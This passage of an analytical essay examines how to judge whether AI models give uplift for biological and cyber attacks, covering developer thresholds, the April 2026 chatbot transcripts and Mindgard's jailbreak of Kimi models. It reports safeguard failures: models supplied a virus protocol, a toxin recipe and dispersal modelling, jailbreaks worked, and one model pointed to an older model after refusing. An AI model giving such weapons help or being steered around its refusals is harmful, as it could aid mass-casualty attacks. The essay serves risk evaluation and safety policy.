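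In seven of Murray and colleagues' nine models, expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than when they had little or none. It was lower in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Phishing showed the largest increase, and no single factor explained the increases across all the models.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the way they produced them supports that advice. Nine human experts made estimates for only one risk model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other risk models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing five invented experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. Claude also made estimates for the ransomware model, where the human experts expected a far larger increase in risk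 than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

The two decreases may be partly artefacts too. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline estimates, and leaving out a small chance of very heavy losses lowers the average even if the typical attack stays the same. The breakdown into four factors is more useful than the results, because people who disagree about a model's risk can use it to find which factor they disagree about.

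### The thresholds developers use

Developers' safety policies generally name levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards, rather than estimating expected damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, has two such levels, High and Critical, for each risk it tracks. OpenAI was still applying that version in late October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

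| Threshold | What the model can do | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables people with a basic technical background to create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes production through connected equipment without human help | None |
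| OpenAI, cyber, High | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | None |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | None |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None |
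| Anthropic, new weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" of a few hundred leading specialists, for a well-funded team | The best AI models of 2023 |

None of these thresholds gives a success rate or a risk ratio. Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" leave the decision to the company's judgement. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI says it weighs all the available evidence. Two people could accept the same trial result and still disagree about whether it meets the definition.

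The fixed dates are good because they prevent risk from building up unnoticed, as described earlier, though researchers will find the tools of 2021 harder to reproduce each year. OpenAI also allows an exception for marginal risk. If a rival releases a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as it announces the change, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

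Some harms fall outside the thresholds. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in 2025 because the risk didn't fit its criteria. It also sets no High or Critical level for radiological weapons, the only kind for which Gupta and colleagues later found material uplift. A company can therefore truthfully say that a model is below every threshold even when it gives real uplift for a harm the thresholds don't cover.

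### Why companies act when they can't rule a danger out

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated it as the company's first model at that level. OpenAI had tightened its controls before it had the final result. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. Anthropic had acted on similar reasoning when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards.

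One reason to act early is that safeguards take time to build. Under OpenAI's framework, the company should start work on them once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal decision. Another reason is that a test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and attackers may later find better methods. OpenAI therefore treats every such result as a lower bound.

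The costs are also very unequal. Suppose the chance that a model has crossed a threshold is q, the safeguards cost C, and they would prevent expected harm of H if the model had crossed it. They are worth having when:

q × H > C, or q > C / H

If the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $2 billion in expected harm, they are worthwhile whenever q is above 2.5%. A company could reasonably adopt them even if it thought the model was 90% likely to be harmless. If the safeguards would stop only half of the harm, q would have to be above 5%. The argument can justify almost any restriction if somebody imagines a large enough H, so anyone who uses it should say where both figures come from.

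A developer's decision to add safeguards is therefore weak evidence that its model is dangerous. A company may also be right that one transcript contains nothing useful, but still be unable to rule out that the model could help an attacker.

A threshold also describes what a model can do, while safeguards determine much of what users can get from it. OpenAI rated GPT-6.1 Terra as Critical in cyber and released it to most paying users with Astra's protections. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November that OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws, and limited it to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

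### Two ways to be wrong

Someone who judges a published example can dismiss a real danger or restrict harmless knowledge.

The first mistake harms the victims of an attack, most of whom will have had no say in the model's release. The developer would bear only part of the loss. The second mistake harms students, doctors and researchers who can't get an answer, and patients who would have benefited from their work. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody notices a drug that was never discovered.

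Developers can't completely separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* points out that the abilities behind scientific progress, such as interpreting biological data and guiding experiments, could also help someone make a weapon. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, told The New York Times that the latest version of Evo, a biological AI model he works with, can design proteins to fight cancer but could also invent lethal toxins.

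Even an accurate filter will mostly stop innocent people, because attackers are rare. Suppose ten of every million biology questions come from people planning harm, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It will block about 20,000 legitimate questions to stop nine or ten dangerous ones. That could be worthwhile if the dangerous answers would help someone cause a pandemic and the other users lose only a few minutes each, but not if the people planning harm could find the same material in a library.

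Vetting users can preserve some of the legitimate work that a restriction would otherwise block. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* promises trusted institutions access to advanced biological models, and Anthropic exempts trusted users from some of its filters. A complete ban could prevent useful work such as finding security flaws. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. But students and independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them, so restrictions would still fall heavily on them.

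The mistakes also differ in how easily a developer can correct them. A developer can lift a filter once tests show the answers were harmless, but it can't undo an attack or recall an open-weight model. This is a reason to lean towards restriction during testing, and to set a date for reviewing the decision.

### The April 2026 transcripts

The New York Times article that introduced this subject contains four conversations detailed enough to judge. Three came from Kevin Esvelt, the MIT scientist who also ran the mirror-bacteria test. He has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and wants companies to withhold more biological information from the public. When he tests chatbots, he sometimes poses as a crime writer or an ethicist, but often he presents himself as a scientist.

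The first is the conversation about airborne dispersal mentioned earlier. Esvelt asked ChatGPT about dropping substances from weather balloons. ChatGPT declined to model the spread of biological material, giving pollen as an example, and then modelled how pollen would spread over a large city. OpenAI said this did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm.

The second came from a scientist in the American Midwest who asked not to be named. He asked Google's Deep Research tool for a step-by-step protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and it wrote 8,000 words. He said the answer was not entirely accurate but could have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. Google replied that its newest models would no longer answer this request. The newspaper added that, in a recent report, Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing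 high-risk biological questions. Google and the newspaper can both be right, because a developer can block one request and still miss many others.

Anthropic's Claude gave Esvelt a recipe for a new toxin, adapted from a cancer drug, that would sterilise rodents. He said a biologist could adapt it to people relatively easily. Alexandra Sanderford, the Anthropic safety leader, disagreed, again saying that plausible text is different from what a person would need to act.

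Google's Gemini listed five pathogens for him that could harm the cattle industry, estimated the economic damage from each, and called one "historically catastrophic". Google said that the chats came from an earlier model, and that its biologists had found the information to be publicly available and not harmful.

The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. It quoted some of their views but didn't report an overall verdict from them. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought logistical details like those in the balloon chat could help skilled biologists refine a plan. He said experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at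 Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus, a task he compared to reassembling a Swiss watch. He was more concerned about experienced people using AI.

Retellings made some of these claims stronger. Futurism wrote that a model had given David Relman "viable" instructions for making and releasing a deadly pathogen, a word The New York Times had not used. Futurism also presented OpenAI's reply as a statement about expert stress testing in general, although OpenAI was answering a question about the balloon chat. The first report of a claim is a better basis for judging it than a retelling.

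### Applying the five questions

| | Balloon chat | Virus protocol | Toxin recipe | Livestock list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model answer? | Answered: yes | Answered: yes | Answered: yes | Answered: yes |
| Is the answer correct and complete? | Partly answered | Partly answered | Open | Partly answered |
| Does it add to a search? | Open | Open | Open | Partly answered |
| Do people achieve more with it? | Open | Open | Open | Open |
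| Is harm more likely, or worse? | Open | Open | Open | Open |

**Did the model answer?** All four models answered, but that is a safeguard failure only if they should have refused. The balloon chat is the clearest case, since ChatGPT had just said that such modelling was too easy to misuse. Google's decision to block the protocol request suggests that it would now count an answer as a failure. The other two cases are less clear, because vets and farmers have good reasons to ask which diseases would do the most damage to cattle, and pest controllers may want to sterilise rodents. The article doesn't say how many attempts any of the answers took.

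The reporters' own tests are useful because they don't depend on a specialist's questions. With a standard jailbreak, they got ChatGPT to discuss details of a lethal virus. Claude refused to answer certain questions about an agricultural microbe but suggested switching to an older model, which described the conditions the microbe would need to destroy a crop. Sanderford said the switch was intentional because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. That policy is sensible if the older model lacks the knowledge to help, but this example suggests Anthropic should check this for each topic.

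**Is the answer correct and complete?** The only published assessment of the protocol comes from the person who obtained it. He found errors, but readers don't know whether they would stop a novice or a trained virologist. A longer answer isn't necessarily more reliable, since it has more steps that could be wrong. Kuhn's comment supports the usefulness of the balloon chat only in general terms, and nobody reported checking the pollen model. The toxin answer is the most uncertain, because Esvelt's warning depends on adapting the toxin to people, a further step that Claude didn't describe in anything the newspaper published.

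**Does it add to a search?** Google's reply about the livestock list is plausible because veterinary authorities publish information about serious animal diseases. But the company published no search to support it, and a ranking by damage could still save an attacker some work. For the other three conversations, neither side offered evidence about what a search would have found. A paired search test could supply the missing evidence fairly cheaply, with vetted searchers handling the protocol and the toxin.

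**Do people achieve more with it?** None of the conversations had a control group. The closest thing to a practical demonstration was in 2023, when Esvelt asked ChatGPT how to assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. The newspaper says the instructions were accurate and listed the materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting. This shows he could obtain the materials, but as a genetic engineer he could presumably have done so without a chatbot. The Active Site trial suggests that models from mid-2025 didn't greatly help novices finish laboratory tasks of this kind, though it didn't cover skilled people or current models.

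Kuhn's argument about skilled people deserves more attention than it has received. Suppose an attack requires both making an agent and delivering it, and a model's logistical ideas raise the chance of successful delivery from 10% to 20%. The overall chance of success rises from 5% to 10% for a skilled person with a 50% chance of making the agent, and from 0.1% to 0.2% for a novice with a 1% chance. Both chances double, but the skilled person gains 5 percentage points and the novice gains 0.1.

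There is little evidence for the argument. OpenAI's 2024 study of biologists included a task on releasing an agent, but it found no significant gains, and the model it tested is now very old. A better test would give trained people a safe planning problem with similar logistics and compare their plans with and without a current model. Kuhn was describing skilled people who could already make a known agent and needed help to use it. That kind of help seems to fall between OpenAI's two biological thresholds, because High concerns novices who create known threats and Critical mainly concerns experts who develop new ones.

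**Is harm more likely, or worse?** Dozens of experts told the newspaper that AI and other recent technologies had meaningfully increased the risk of a biological attack by enlarging the pool of people who could carry one out. The transcripts can't confirm that this pool has grown. The balloon chat and the livestock list, if they matter, would mostly increase the damage from a successful attack, and the protocol would raise the chance of success. The newspaper reports that most experts still think a major biological catastrophe is unlikely, and it counts only a few dozen fairly small attacks since 1970.

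The scientists and the companies were often answering different questions. When Google called its information publicly available, it was addressing whether people could find it by searching, and it implicitly conceded that the information was roughly correct. OpenAI addressed what people can do, and the companies' joint complaint that the chats lacked detail was about completeness. Any of these replies could be right without contradicting the scientists' claim that the models had produced material they should have withheld.

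The missing evidence is the full conversations, a blind expert review, a paired search test and a trial of logistical planning with skilled participants.

### The Kimi tests

A second case from 2026 is simpler to judge. In July, the security firm Mindgard jailbroke two models from the Chinese company Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and obtained advice on biological weapons and assassinations. It emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, then published its findings on 12 September. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), drawing on the BBC's report, recounts Mindgard's claim that Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked the company for comment that month.

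Almost all the evidence is about safeguards. Mindgard says that once the jailbreak had worked, the models volunteered further harmful suggestions, which suggests that the failure was broad. But Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the researchers did not establish whether any of the advice would work. The evidence is therefore enough to answer only the first of the five questions.

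Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. This is consistent with Mindgard's result, because a jailbreak can still work on a model that refuses most requests. Moonshot also said it welcomed outside testing and was conducting an internal review.

Kimi is an open-weight model, so the jailbreak makes little difference to people who run their own copy and can remove its safeguards. It matters more whether Kimi can produce information that would help an attacker, and Mindgard's tests don't show whether it can. An expert review of the biological advice would therefore be more useful than another jailbreak.

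### A scale of verdicts

Most disputes over a published example fit somewhere on this scale:

| Verdict | Evidence it requires | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard failed | The full conversation, the model's version and settings, and a policy that the answer broke | Repair the safeguard and test it again |
| The answer would work | Blind expert review, for a stated kind of user | Restrict similar answers while further tests are under way |
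| The answer adds to a search | A paired search test with suitable searchers | Plan a trial, and prepare stronger safeguards |
| Uplift demonstrated | A randomised trial on a safe proxy task | Compare the result with the developer's thresholds, and decide who should have access |

The verdicts don't always come in this order. A trial can show uplift from answers that no safeguard was meant to block, and a model that gives one faulty answer may still provide uplift. The responses are only defaults, because a model that might help someone cause a pandemic justifies stronger action on weaker evidence than one that might help someone write scam emails.

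After an hour's reading, a careful reader can usually say whether a safeguard failed and which of the five questions each side is answering. A safeguard failed in the balloon chat, the virus protocol and the Kimi tests, though for the protocol this judgment relies on Google's later decision to block the request. It isn't clear that one failed for the toxin recipe or the livestock list, because it isn't obvious that the models should have refused. An hour is not enough to conclude that any of the answers would work or that they are harmless. At this stage, the fair description of uplift is "not shown", and a company shouldn't report that as "none".

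Expert review and a search test, which might take a few weeks, can support much more specific conclusions. Reviewers might find that the virus protocol contains an error that would stop a novice but that a virologist would correct in a day. The protocol would then remain a concern only for people with training. Searchers might find everything in the livestock list within an afternoon, in which case the list would no longer be a good example of uplift. If the searchers missed several correct and necessary steps that the model had supplied, uplift would be plausible enough to justify precautions and a trial, but still unproven, since the people in the threat model might fail for other reasons.

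**After a trial**, researchers can say how much a particular model helped a particular group with a particular task, and how uncertain the figure is. For example, they might report that trained biologists using the model completed a safe planning task 20 percentage points more often than those using search, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32 points. That would demonstrate uplift on the task. If the interval ran from −4 to +4 points, the company could say it had ruled out a gain of more than 4 points for such people, as long as the model's safeguards had been off and the task resembled the real one. Researchers couldn't calculate the expected damage from either result, because nobody has good estimates of the other three factors for biological attacks.
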